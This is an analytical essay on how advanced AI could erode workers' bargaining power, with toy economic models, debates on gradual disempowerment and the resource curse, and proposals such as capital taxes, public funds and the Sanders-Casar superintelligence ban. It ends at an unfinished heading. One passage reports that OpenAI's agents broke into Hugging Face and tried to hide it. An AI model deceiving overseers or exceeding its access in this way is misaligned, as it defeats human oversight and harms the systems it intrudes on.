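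Looking dangerous can seriously hurt a company. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

### Sincere and profitable

Extinction warnings could serve AI companies even if the people who give them sincerely believe them. In 1894 American fire insurers began paying for a laboratory, now called UL, to test electrical equipment, which was burning down buildings. The insurers saved money whenever the laboratory prevented a fire, but the danger was real.

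Unlike the insurers, AI companies also make the equipment, but selection can explain how sincere people ended up in that position. In 2015, many people thought AI might become powerful enough to be dangerous. Some of them stayed in universities or wrote books. Others decided it was safest to build it first, and only they needed billions of dollars. Investors gave the money to founders who were convinced the technology would be enormously powerful, a conviction that leads to both fear and ambition. The founders who attracted the most money now run the largest companies, so their warnings get the most coverage.

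It can be hard to separate a warning about AI from promotion. Cotra notes that in the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. American law requires companies that sell shares to tell buyers about serious risks, so Anthropic could hardly have left this one out. The same disclosure might prompt a regulator to inspect the company and encourage investors to buy its shares.

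## What happens to workers' bargaining power if machines can do most work?

Anyone who buys shares in an AI company is partly betting that its machines will do work that employers now pay people to do. If that happens, workers could lose bargaining power as well as wages. Owners and governments have often made concessions to workers because they needed them, and some socialists and safety researchers think advanced AI could end that dependence. They see AI as the central economic question, so they don't consider worrying about it a distraction from economics.

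Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. This sounds like the attention version of the distraction claim, but Carvalho also needs people to take AGI seriously, because he worries that it will concentrate the world economy in a few hands and break democratic institutions.

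### Why owners and governments gave way

In December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside General Motors' factories and refused to leave. One factory held the dies that stamped body parts for several of the company's makes, so a few thousand people could stop most of its production. General Motors had far more money than the strikers, but it couldn't make cars without them, and after 44 days it recognized their union.

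Governments have depended on ordinary people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because it could hardly refuse it to men who had fought in the First World War. In 1986 the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos fled after many of his soldiers changed sides or refused to fire on crowds.

Being useful to the powerful isn't enough to give people bargaining power, however. Planters in the American South badly needed the enslaved people who grew their cotton, but those people could not legally leave or refuse to work. Being useful isn't always necessary either. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. The argument about AI therefore depends on whether votes would still influence politicians if most voters had no work to withhold.

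### A toy economy

A simple model with invented numbers shows how wages and bargaining power need not move together. Output is capital to the power 0.3, multiplied by labour to the power 0.7. Employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, so workers together receive 70 percent of all income. With 100 units of capital and 100 people, output is 100 and the wage is 0.7.

Now 900 machine workers are added, each able to do every job exactly as well as a person, so 1,000 workers share the same 100 units of capital. Output rises to 100^0.3 × 1,000^0.7, or about 501, but the wage falls to about 0.35, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to rent a machine. If owners then build ten times as much capital, output reaches 1,000 and the wage returns to 0.7.

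| | People only | With 900 machine workers | With ten times the capital as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 501 | 1,000 |
| Wage per person | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Human labour share | 70% | 7% | 7% |
| Owners' income | 30 | 466 | 930 |
| Output lost if every person strikes | 100% | 7% | 7% |

Workers end up earning what they earned at the start, while the owners' income grows 31-fold. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital and the machines, each person would receive 10.

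The strike figures are more worrying than the wages. At first, a general strike stops production, and the owners lose all their income. At the end, a strike reduces output from 1,000 to about 929 but saves the owners 70 in wages, so they lose only about 1 out of 930. They could let the strike go on for years. The wage is 0.7 in both cases, so a worker couldn't tell from her payslip that she had lost nearly all her bargaining power.

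Compensating people would take a tax of only about 3 percent on the owners' income. This would raise everyone from 0.7 to 1, which is what each person would have had at the start if they had all owned equal shares of the capital. But it would be hard to find anyone who could make the owners pay the tax.

### If some jobs still need people

In the toy economy, machines can do every kind of work. Suppose instead that some work, perhaps nursing or teaching small children, still needs a person. Output then depends on capital to the power 0.3, work that machines can do to the power 0.5, and human-only work to the power 0.2, scaled so that output again starts at 100 and the wage at 0.7.

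With the same 900 machine workers and ten times the capital, all 100 people move into human-only jobs. Output is about 910, and the wage rises to about 1.82. The human share of income still falls from 70 to 20 percent, but people are paid much more than before. They also regain their bargaining power, because with this formula nothing can be produced without them. A real economy wouldn't stop completely without human workers, but a hospital would nearly stop without nurses.

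The human share could even rise if customers keep wanting more of what only people can provide. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that musicians' pay rises with everyone else's even though a string quartet still takes four players.

Even in this happier version, only 29 of the 100 people did human-only work at the start. The other 71 had to change occupation, which a lorry driver in his fifties may find difficult. The list of human-only jobs may also keep shrinking. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discussed how hard it would be to integrate human employees into a machine economy. An employer might prefer a slightly worse machine to a person who slows down all the other machines.

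### Losing power without a robot revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that wages could rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore feel most secure shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

Their larger argument is that companies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody designed these institutions to serve people reliably, and their need for people weakens as AI takes over each of these roles. Each replacement can be sensible on its own, and a company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. Unions lose the power to threaten a strike, and companies that employ almost nobody can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them. AI systems that write most of the news and entertainment might then persuade people that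 handing over more decisions is progress. In this scenario, humanity can permanently lose control without any machine rebelling.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes the best objection to the gradual disempowerment story in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions either need AI systems that don't do what their owners want, or end with power in the hands of a few people. If the systems are obedient, their owners have every reason to notice that they are losing power and to take it back. Davidson therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about other dangers, and worries more about AI systems that seek power.

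Kulveit has answered that people can keep formal authority long after they lose real power. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, though he has very little say over taxes and can't spend the revenue as he likes. But the example only partly supports Kulveit, because English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it, and one was beheaded. Davidson is probably right that the owners of AI would fight too.

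But Davidson's objection should do little to reassure workers. If obedient machines leave all the power with a few owners, a strike would be as useless as if the machines had escaped human control. Socialists have more reason than almost anyone to worry about such concentrated power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest and political conflict. In their account, society slides towards disaster with almost no public opposition, which has seldom happened in history. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

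Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses in November's American elections, which gives him some support. But opposition has to come before machines can run the factories. Workers who strike after that may lose even if they are as angry as the workers in Flint were.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI to the resource curse, economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools because it collects more when its people earn more, while one that relies on oil can neglect its people and still collect the money. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have a similar effect on every government and company that earns its money from machines, since even teaching children to read would bring them no economic return.

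Drago and Laine's most telling example comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, the number of children who died young fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference arose because autocrats build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

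But the resource curse is disputed. The economist Paul Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial", and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that relying on oil had not generally made countries more authoritarian over the long run. Drago and Laine also chose a weak example in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people are very poor despite minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion. Those minerals are still in the ground, so they haven't freed any government from needing taxes, and the country has suffered long wars.

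Replying to a reader who doubted the analogy between AI and oil, Drago and Laine cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's view that economies and institutions shape each other. This is a weaker claim than saying that oil is a curse, but Norway's history supports it. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its public oil fund has grown to more than $300,000 per citizen. If AI resembles oil, who gets the money from it may depend on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

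### When capital no longer needs hands

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate until a war or a tax interrupts it. Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. When capital needs workers to operate it, each unit earns less as owners accumulate more, because a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Workers become more valuable because they have more equipment to use. In Robert Allen's account of the industrial revolution, this is how British wages eventually caught up with output.

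Once robots can build and operate other robots, capital can grow without more workers. Income then depends on what people own, and in the United States wealth is much more unequal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for company shares, which 42 percent of Americans don't own at all. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality in an automated economy might settle at 0.95, even if rich and poor saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

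They expect it to rise further, because rich people save more and can invest in promising companies before the public can. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and hire cheap labour to run them.

The economist Brian Albrecht makes the strongest case against this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that capital's share may rise a long way but argues that labour's share will reach zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing forever without its return falling below what investors require. The second condition could be hard to meet because AI equipment goes out of date so quickly. If it loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, every new machine must return at least 33 percent a year, no matter how many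 already exist. Otherwise investment levels off, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to capital.

Albrecht is probably right that labour's share of income won't fall to zero. But if it settled at 20 or 30 percent, it would be around half of today's share or less, and he himself calls a change on this scale transformative.

Trammell and Patel also argue that democracy can survive after workers are no longer needed. They say that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread destructive power widely. This is logically possible but not very reassuring, since a government with good surveillance could arrest people before they carried out a threat. They make a better, more ordinary argument that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state will no longer need to let people keep high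 earnings as a reward for hard work.

### Capitalism without workers

Many Marxists have a reason to think capitalism could never automate most work. In Marx's theory, only human labour creates new value, while a machine passes on the value that went into making it. A fully automated economy would then produce no profit, and capitalism would abolish itself.

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff reject this consolation in *Inhuman Power* (2019), the fullest Marxist book on the subject. Capital buys a worker's flexible capacity to do whatever job comes up. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could have this capacity too, so capital could exploit it as it exploits people. Capitalism might then continue with most of humanity left over as a surplus population, so socialists could not rely on automation to end it.

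An orthodox Marxist can reply that a worker sells her capacity to work, whereas a company owns its machine, as a farmer owns an ox. Competition would then push the machine's rent down to the cost of making it. The dispute matters to anyone who expects capitalism to collapse on its own, but less to anyone worried about wages, because the owners in the toy economy get rich whichever theory of value is correct.

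Marx's idea of a reserve army of labour is more useful for the years before full automation. Unemployed people compete for jobs, which keeps down the pay of those who have them. *AI Replacement Theory* (2026), by Reform and Revolution, a group within the Democratic Socialists of America, applies this idea to Dario Amodei's suggestion that people may one day work only 15 to 20 hours a week. It argues that under capitalism, workers replaced by AI will join the unemployed rather than gain that leisure. Employers may not even have to replace anyone, because staff who believe a machine could do their jobs will hesitate to ask for a raise, even if they are wrong about the machine.

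### People who expect slower change

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts commentators by how soon they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs they expect to appear. "The alarmed", who include Amodei and Sam Altman, think AI will reach that point within five to ten years and may outpace the creation of new jobs. "The patient", who include Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, think it will take more than ten years because AI is brittle and fails on unusual cases, and because organizations are slow to change.

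In 2024, Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise overall productivity in the American economy by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of work and that using it would pay for itself within a decade in 23 percent of those cases, which is less than 5 percent of all work. The estimate relied on studies of much weaker models than today's, so it is no longer a reliable forecast. The argument that organizations change slowly has held up better. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to change its routines and persuade its insurers.

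Fortune (2026) describes Acemoglu as frustrated both with people who are sure AI will benefit everyone and with sceptics who deny it has any real ability. If he and others who expect slower change are right, workers have longer to secure their position. Tawil argues that the case for starting now doesn't depend on knowing whose forecast is correct.

### What the American figures show

American workers are already receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces. The labour share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Earlier figures come from Matt Phillips's Axios article *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The agency revises its estimates, so small differences between distant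 years mean little.

| Quarter | US labour share |
|---|---|
| End of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Start of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

Another measure, from the Commerce Department, is the share of the economy's total income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. It fell to 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which that share is less than half.

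Most of the fall in labor's share of US income came too early for AI to have caused it. In a November speech summarized in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. The share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so more than half of the drop since 2000 happened long before ChatGPT. Economists usually blame some mixture of weaker unions, competition from imports and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

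AI may still have contributed to the latest decline. Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation. Corporate profits rose 9 percent between the first and second quarters. But the construction boom could explain part of this. When a chip designer earns enormous profits by selling to data centres, capital's share rises even if AI hasn't replaced any workers.

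Studies of employment come closer to testing whether AI is replacing workers. In a 2025 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used millions of American payroll records to compare jobs that AI could largely do, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it could not. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The pattern also appeared when they compared workers within the same company, so a bad year at one firm is a less likely explanation.

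That is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the cause. Technology companies might have cut back on junior programmers anyway, because interest rates had risen sharply in 2022 and the companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but two years after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours bigger than a percent or two. Yale's Budget Lab likewise found no unusual change in the mix of American occupations up to the summer of 2025.

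All three studies use data that end in 2025 or earlier, so they measure the effects of weaker AI than employers can buy now. There is therefore little evidence that AI has already weakened workers as a class, and even less that it won't. In September, Crosby still described unemployment as relatively low.

### Taxing the owners

If some jobs still need people, workers could win new taxes or public ownership later, by striking if necessary. If machines can do nearly everything, workers would have to win these beforehand and then find a way to keep them.

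Trammell and Patel want a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth, and a heavier one on large inheritances. It has to be worldwide because investors can move their money. Suppose one of two countries raises its tax and investors send all new money to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. At a 100 percent return, which robots that build robots might earn, it would take a year at most.

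Albrecht thinks the tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it, because owners could respond by saving less. Workers would then have less equipment, so they would produce and earn less. In the toy economy with human-only jobs, the outcome depends heavily on how owners react. If a 50 percent tax on income from capital and machines leads owners to hold half as much capital and half as many machines, the wage drops from 1.82 to about 1.05, but the tax pays each person about 2.09, leaving people much better off. If savers instead insist on the same return after tax as before it, as Albrecht assumes, machine workers would no longer be worth building, and each person would have about 0.66 from wages and the tax together, less than before the machines existed.

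Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. People who already have more money than they can spend may keep saving even if the return is low. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth, and that the slowdown would persist in an economy that grows by accumulating machines.

A legislature can also cut a capital tax in any budget, so workers would have to defend it long after they had lost the power to strike for it.

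### Owning part of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the big AI laboratories to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. In the toy economy where machines can do everything, a fund that owned half the capital and machines could pay each person 4.65 on top of a wage of 0.7. Altman's American Equity Fund is based on the same idea but would acquire shares gradually.

A fund is somewhat harder to reverse than a tax, because its opponents have to take away something that people already own. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The dividend is very popular, but the governor still cut it roughly in half in 2016, when oil revenue fell.

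Some socialists dislike the plan for a different reason. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a machine for moving income and power from labour to capital, and proposes a socialist movement against it. Citizens who receive dividends from AI companies gain when those companies replace workers, so the fund could lead people to support automation that puts their neighbours out of work. But the machines may replace those workers whether or not the public owns any shares, and without a fund the unemployed would get none of the gains.

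### Promising the profits in advance

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary remedy called the windfall clause, a binding promise an AI company would sign to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of the world's output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

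With world output at around $120 trillion, a company that made $2.4 trillion in a year would give away about $250 billion, or roughly $30 for every person on Earth. The payments become large only if one company earns a sizable fraction of the world's income.

The clause costs companies almost nothing while such profits are a distant prospect, which is the best reason to expect them to sign. It also doesn't depend on pressure from workers. But OpenAI's history suggests that such a promise may not last. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, originally at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit. In October 2025, when it needed far more capital and investors objected to this arrangement, it removed the caps and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. That stake is very valuable, but the non-profit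 no longer has a claim to all returns above a limit.

### Owning all of it

Full public ownership would most directly settle how income is distributed. Trammell and Patel, who are not socialists, say that once machines do all the work, the main reason to keep private property is to spread power. Without that reason, they write, "we might as well go fully communist" and share the proceeds equally.

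Public ownership of the machines can also concentrate power. A minister who controls 900 machine workers can ignore a strike as easily as a shareholder can, and no longer needs anyone's taxes. Oil states are a warning to socialists because many of them own their oil companies. Saudi Arabia's state owns nearly all of Saudi Aramco, and Norway's state owns two-thirds of Equinor. Norwegians can vote their government out and Saudis cannot, so only Norwegians have much control over what public ownership does for them.

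Public ownership is also the hardest of these remedies to win, since the owners would lose everything. Workers would need all the leverage they have now, partly to make sure that the new owner still answered to them once it could run the economy without them.

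## Can economic reform and AI safety be pursued in one political programme?

Safety advocates and the socialists who take AGI seriously are working to a similar deadline. Safety advocates want binding rules before a company builds a system nobody can control, and the socialists want taxes or public ownership while employers still need human workers. Both groups need a legislature to overrule the same few companies within the next few years, so they have an obvious reason to cooperate. But their demands may not fit together, and people who would vote for one might not vote for the other.

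### The case for one programme

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office under President Biden, made an early case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*. They complained that AI companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats the people and organizations around an AI system as part of the system. They also argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count, and that the public should debate whether to build extremely powerful AI at all.

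Lazar and Nelson asked who decides, and they did not blame capitalism. But a socialist can easily extend their argument, because the owners of a private company usually choose its directors, and the directors choose which risks to take.

In *Obsolete*, Lovely wants people to think of AGI as a machine that produces labour, as other machines produce goods. He calls it the "Obsoleting Machine". He adds two problems to the usual one of alignment. The economic problem is that competing companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and the geopolitical problem is that governments use their rivals as an excuse to hurry. He thinks solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary, because a perfectly obedient Obsoleting Machine would still put people out of work, and deciding not to build it would avoid both the job losses and the danger of misalignment without any technical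 solution.

Christopher Webb, who reviewed the book for Jacobin, notices how much Lovely's three camps overlap. Worriers and accelerationists both think AGI is possible, but disagree about whether to rush towards it. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry. Critics and accelerationists both object to basing today's laws on a hypothetical catastrophe. Lovely's reformers combine the worriers' view of the technology with the critics' view of the companies. The book's companion website, AI Reform, rejects purely technical solutions and calls governance "the essential lever".

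Lovely has good evidence that competition makes both problems worse, but two problems with a common cause can still need different remedies. Cars cause both crashes and air pollution, and seat belts don't reduce pollution. A joint programme is much easier to defend if some measures help with both problems.

In the invented race between two laboratories, for example, the winner gained 10, a careless laboratory always beat a careful one, and a careless winner had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each laboratory lost 30. Suppose the public now takes half of the winner's prize, roughly as it would under Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed fund.

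| One laboratory's expected result | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 2.5 | −3 |
| It is careless | 1.5 | −0.75 |

If the public share is above a quarter, a laboratory does better by being careful when its rival is careful, which was not true when the winner kept everything. It still does better by cutting corners when its rival is careless, so the laboratories would still need inspectors. The economic reform and the inspections would therefore work better together than either would alone.

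Public shareholding discourages carelessness only if a disaster would hurt the owners in a way that the public's stake doesn't reduce, such as by killing them. If the disaster is only a financial loss and the public bears half of it, a laboratory facing a careful rival has an expected payoff of 3 if it is careless and 2.5 if it is careful, so public shareholding would do nothing to discourage ordinary accidents.

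### From lost jobs to a ban on superintelligence

Sanders has gone further than any other American politician in trying to combine economic reform with AI safety. He started with jobs. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's health, education and labour committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The figure is closer to a guess than a forecast, because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation's work machines could do.

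In a *Guardian* article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders listed AI's effects on the economy, war, children and the environment, and added that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in control of the planet. In February 2026 he visited the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to meet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the meeting as part of a change in the AI safety movement too, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues had for decades regarded persuading the general public as a distraction.

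On 25 March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office presented this as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The halt would last until Congress passed a law to stop AI companies from releasing products that threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections, because companies could otherwise build abroad.

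Sanders put his demand for public ownership in a separate bill in June. The bill would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The public would appoint half of the companies' directors, according to the speech In These Times published as *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*. In principle, those directors could vote against a dangerous training run, which would make the fund a safety measure as well as a source of income. But with half the votes they could only block decisions, not make them on their own, and they might hesitate to reduce a dividend that every voter receives.

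Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its model Astra on the same day as his announcement. Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

The full bill followed on 23 September, with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, as its sponsor in the House. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) lists its main terms:

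- a permanent ban on superintelligence;
- a pause in the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- federal approval before companies can deploy advanced systems;
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

The bill would also require companies to submit their plans to the department before starting development, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports, and would require the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Some employees of the leading AI laboratories endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

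### What would the bill ban?

The answer depends partly on whether the bill covers systems that only match human abilities. News reports described a ban on systems that exceed them, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that matches people across most kinds of mental work is AGI, so the bill would ban the Obsoleting Machine along with superintelligence. If Brockman is right about Astra, the bill might also ban a product that was already on sale.

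A ban on AI that can match people across a broad range of work would also be a labour policy, because it would outlaw the technology that could leave workers with no bargaining power, whether or not that technology could escape human control. But companies could obey the ban and still replace workers one occupation at a time, for example by automating accounting with one program and customer service with another.

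The bill also forbids "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Existing models may already be able to deceive humans, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide their break-in at Hugging Face. Casar said the bill would not stop all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. How much AI it would stop depends on how a regulator measures deception.

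Sanders's bills also work against each other. If a 50 percent stake is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion, partly because investors hope they will build AGI. If Congress made AGI illegal, the shares would probably lose value, and so would the fund. Citizens who relied on the fund's dividends would then have a financial reason to want the ban repealed. This doesn't make the programme incoherent, since a government can own part of a tobacco company while discouraging smoking, as Japan's does. But the government's interest in profits tends to weaken its health policy.

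### A shared platform in Washington

Eight days before the bill appeared, Sanders and Casar spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an invitation-only meeting that Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organized at a Washington hotel. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) lists the other speakers, including the heads of the teachers' and actors' unions and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Steve Bannon spoke immediately before or after Sanders. The Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy also took part, as did Amy Kremer, whose earlier organization held the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

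In his speech, Sanders went through lost jobs, lonely teenagers, weaker schooling, surveillance and faked videos before he came to loss of control, which he called more alarming than any of them. He linked them all to the handful of very rich people who make the decisions about AI, and said, "The people of this country must make the decisions." His argument is close to Lazar and Nelson's, but he adds the role of the oligarchs.

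The meeting launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations that planned to lobby state legislatures from January. It also started a "freeze AI" campaign, with a national walkout planned for 20 October. Kremer's current group, Humans First, was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centres. The group employs Alex McCoy to build a coalition on the left.

Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported for the news site Semafor that on 7 October another campaign group, Guardrails Action, warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, found that progressives in Congress saw the superintelligence ban as a priority for potential presidential candidates as well as for Congress.

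The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects for AI regulation, but not necessarily for the Sanders programme. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals for regulating the most powerful models were in circulation by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three is law, and President Trump could veto any of them. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

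These proposals take up the inspection and approval that Sanders wanted. None of the features they share would give workers any income or ownership.

### Socialists who object

In an article for the World Socialist Web Site, which belongs to a Trotskyist organization, Joseph Kishore condemned the Assembly as an alliance between union officials and the "fascist right". He thinks Sanders and the union leaders gave Bannon and Kremer respectability, weakened the opposition to Trump and channelled it in a reactionary direction. He also objects to the funding of the organizer, the Future of Life Institute, which started with $10 million from Elon Musk and in 2021 received cryptocurrency worth some $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum network. In 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with an antisemitic Swedish news site, but later withdrew the offer.

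The complaint about legitimacy has some merit. Blackburn has promised mass deportations, and an immigrant warehouse worker may reasonably doubt that a "pro-human" coalition that includes Blackburn includes everyone. It would also be hard to get Roy, a leader of the small-government House Freedom Caucus, to support public ownership. But Sanders needs Republican votes to pass a ban over Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses, and legislators can vote for the same bill for opposite reasons. Kishore's case is stronger against turning the alliance into a lasting political movement than against using it to pass one law.

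Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from another American Trotskyist group, is sceptical of regulation itself. It notes that the executives who asked for a slowdown in September also asked for tighter restrictions on sales to China, and concludes that they want the government to protect them from foreign rivals and upstarts. It argues instead that the people who build and run data centres could threaten to strike to win control over the technology for themselves and the surrounding communities, because the United States depends on AI for military power and economic growth.

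This is a serious proposal because it identifies people who still have leverage. It resembles the sit-down strike at Flint, though a strike at a data centre would probably do less damage. A data centre employs many people during construction but few afterwards, and a company can often move its computing to another site within hours, so electricians across many sites would have to strike together. Even then, no American union could check what a laboratory in China was training, whereas a government could negotiate inspections.

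A union with the right to stop unsafe work would nevertheless be useful to safety advocates. If an AI company's managers wanted to continue a training run that looked dangerous, the union could stop it without relying on the managers or the regulator. Miners and construction workers in many countries already have such a right.

Workers Vanguard's point about the state is stronger on the question of who would be in charge. Under the Sanders bill, a department would write the rules that end the pause. If President Trump chose its head, he could pick someone who shared his belief that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that person could write weak rules within weeks. The permanent ban is harder to evade, but someone in government would still have to decide whether a model violated it.

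The Revolutionary Communist International, another Trotskyist organization, denies the danger that the ban is meant to prevent. Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, argues that AI cannot improve itself without limit because its abilities come from huge amounts of computing power and human writing. He also points out that Jacob Coxon, after resigning from Anthropic, proposed no concrete measures and told interviewers that current models pose no risk of extinction.

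Limits on data and computing power may well slow AI self-improvement, but Wittekindt makes the much stronger claim that runaway self-improvement is impossible with today's technology. METR's finding in October that AI might already have doubled the pace of research at Anthropic makes such certainty hard to justify, though it does not prove him wrong. And if he is right, we would give up very little by banning superintelligence.

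Some socialists accept neither the ban nor the job forecasts behind it. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but he also expects employers to use it to make work less skilled and hold down pay. He wants workers to put the technology under public control and use it to get rid of drudgery. Someone with that hope might object that a law against AGI would ban a technology that could shorten everyone's working day.

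### Which demand would they drop first?

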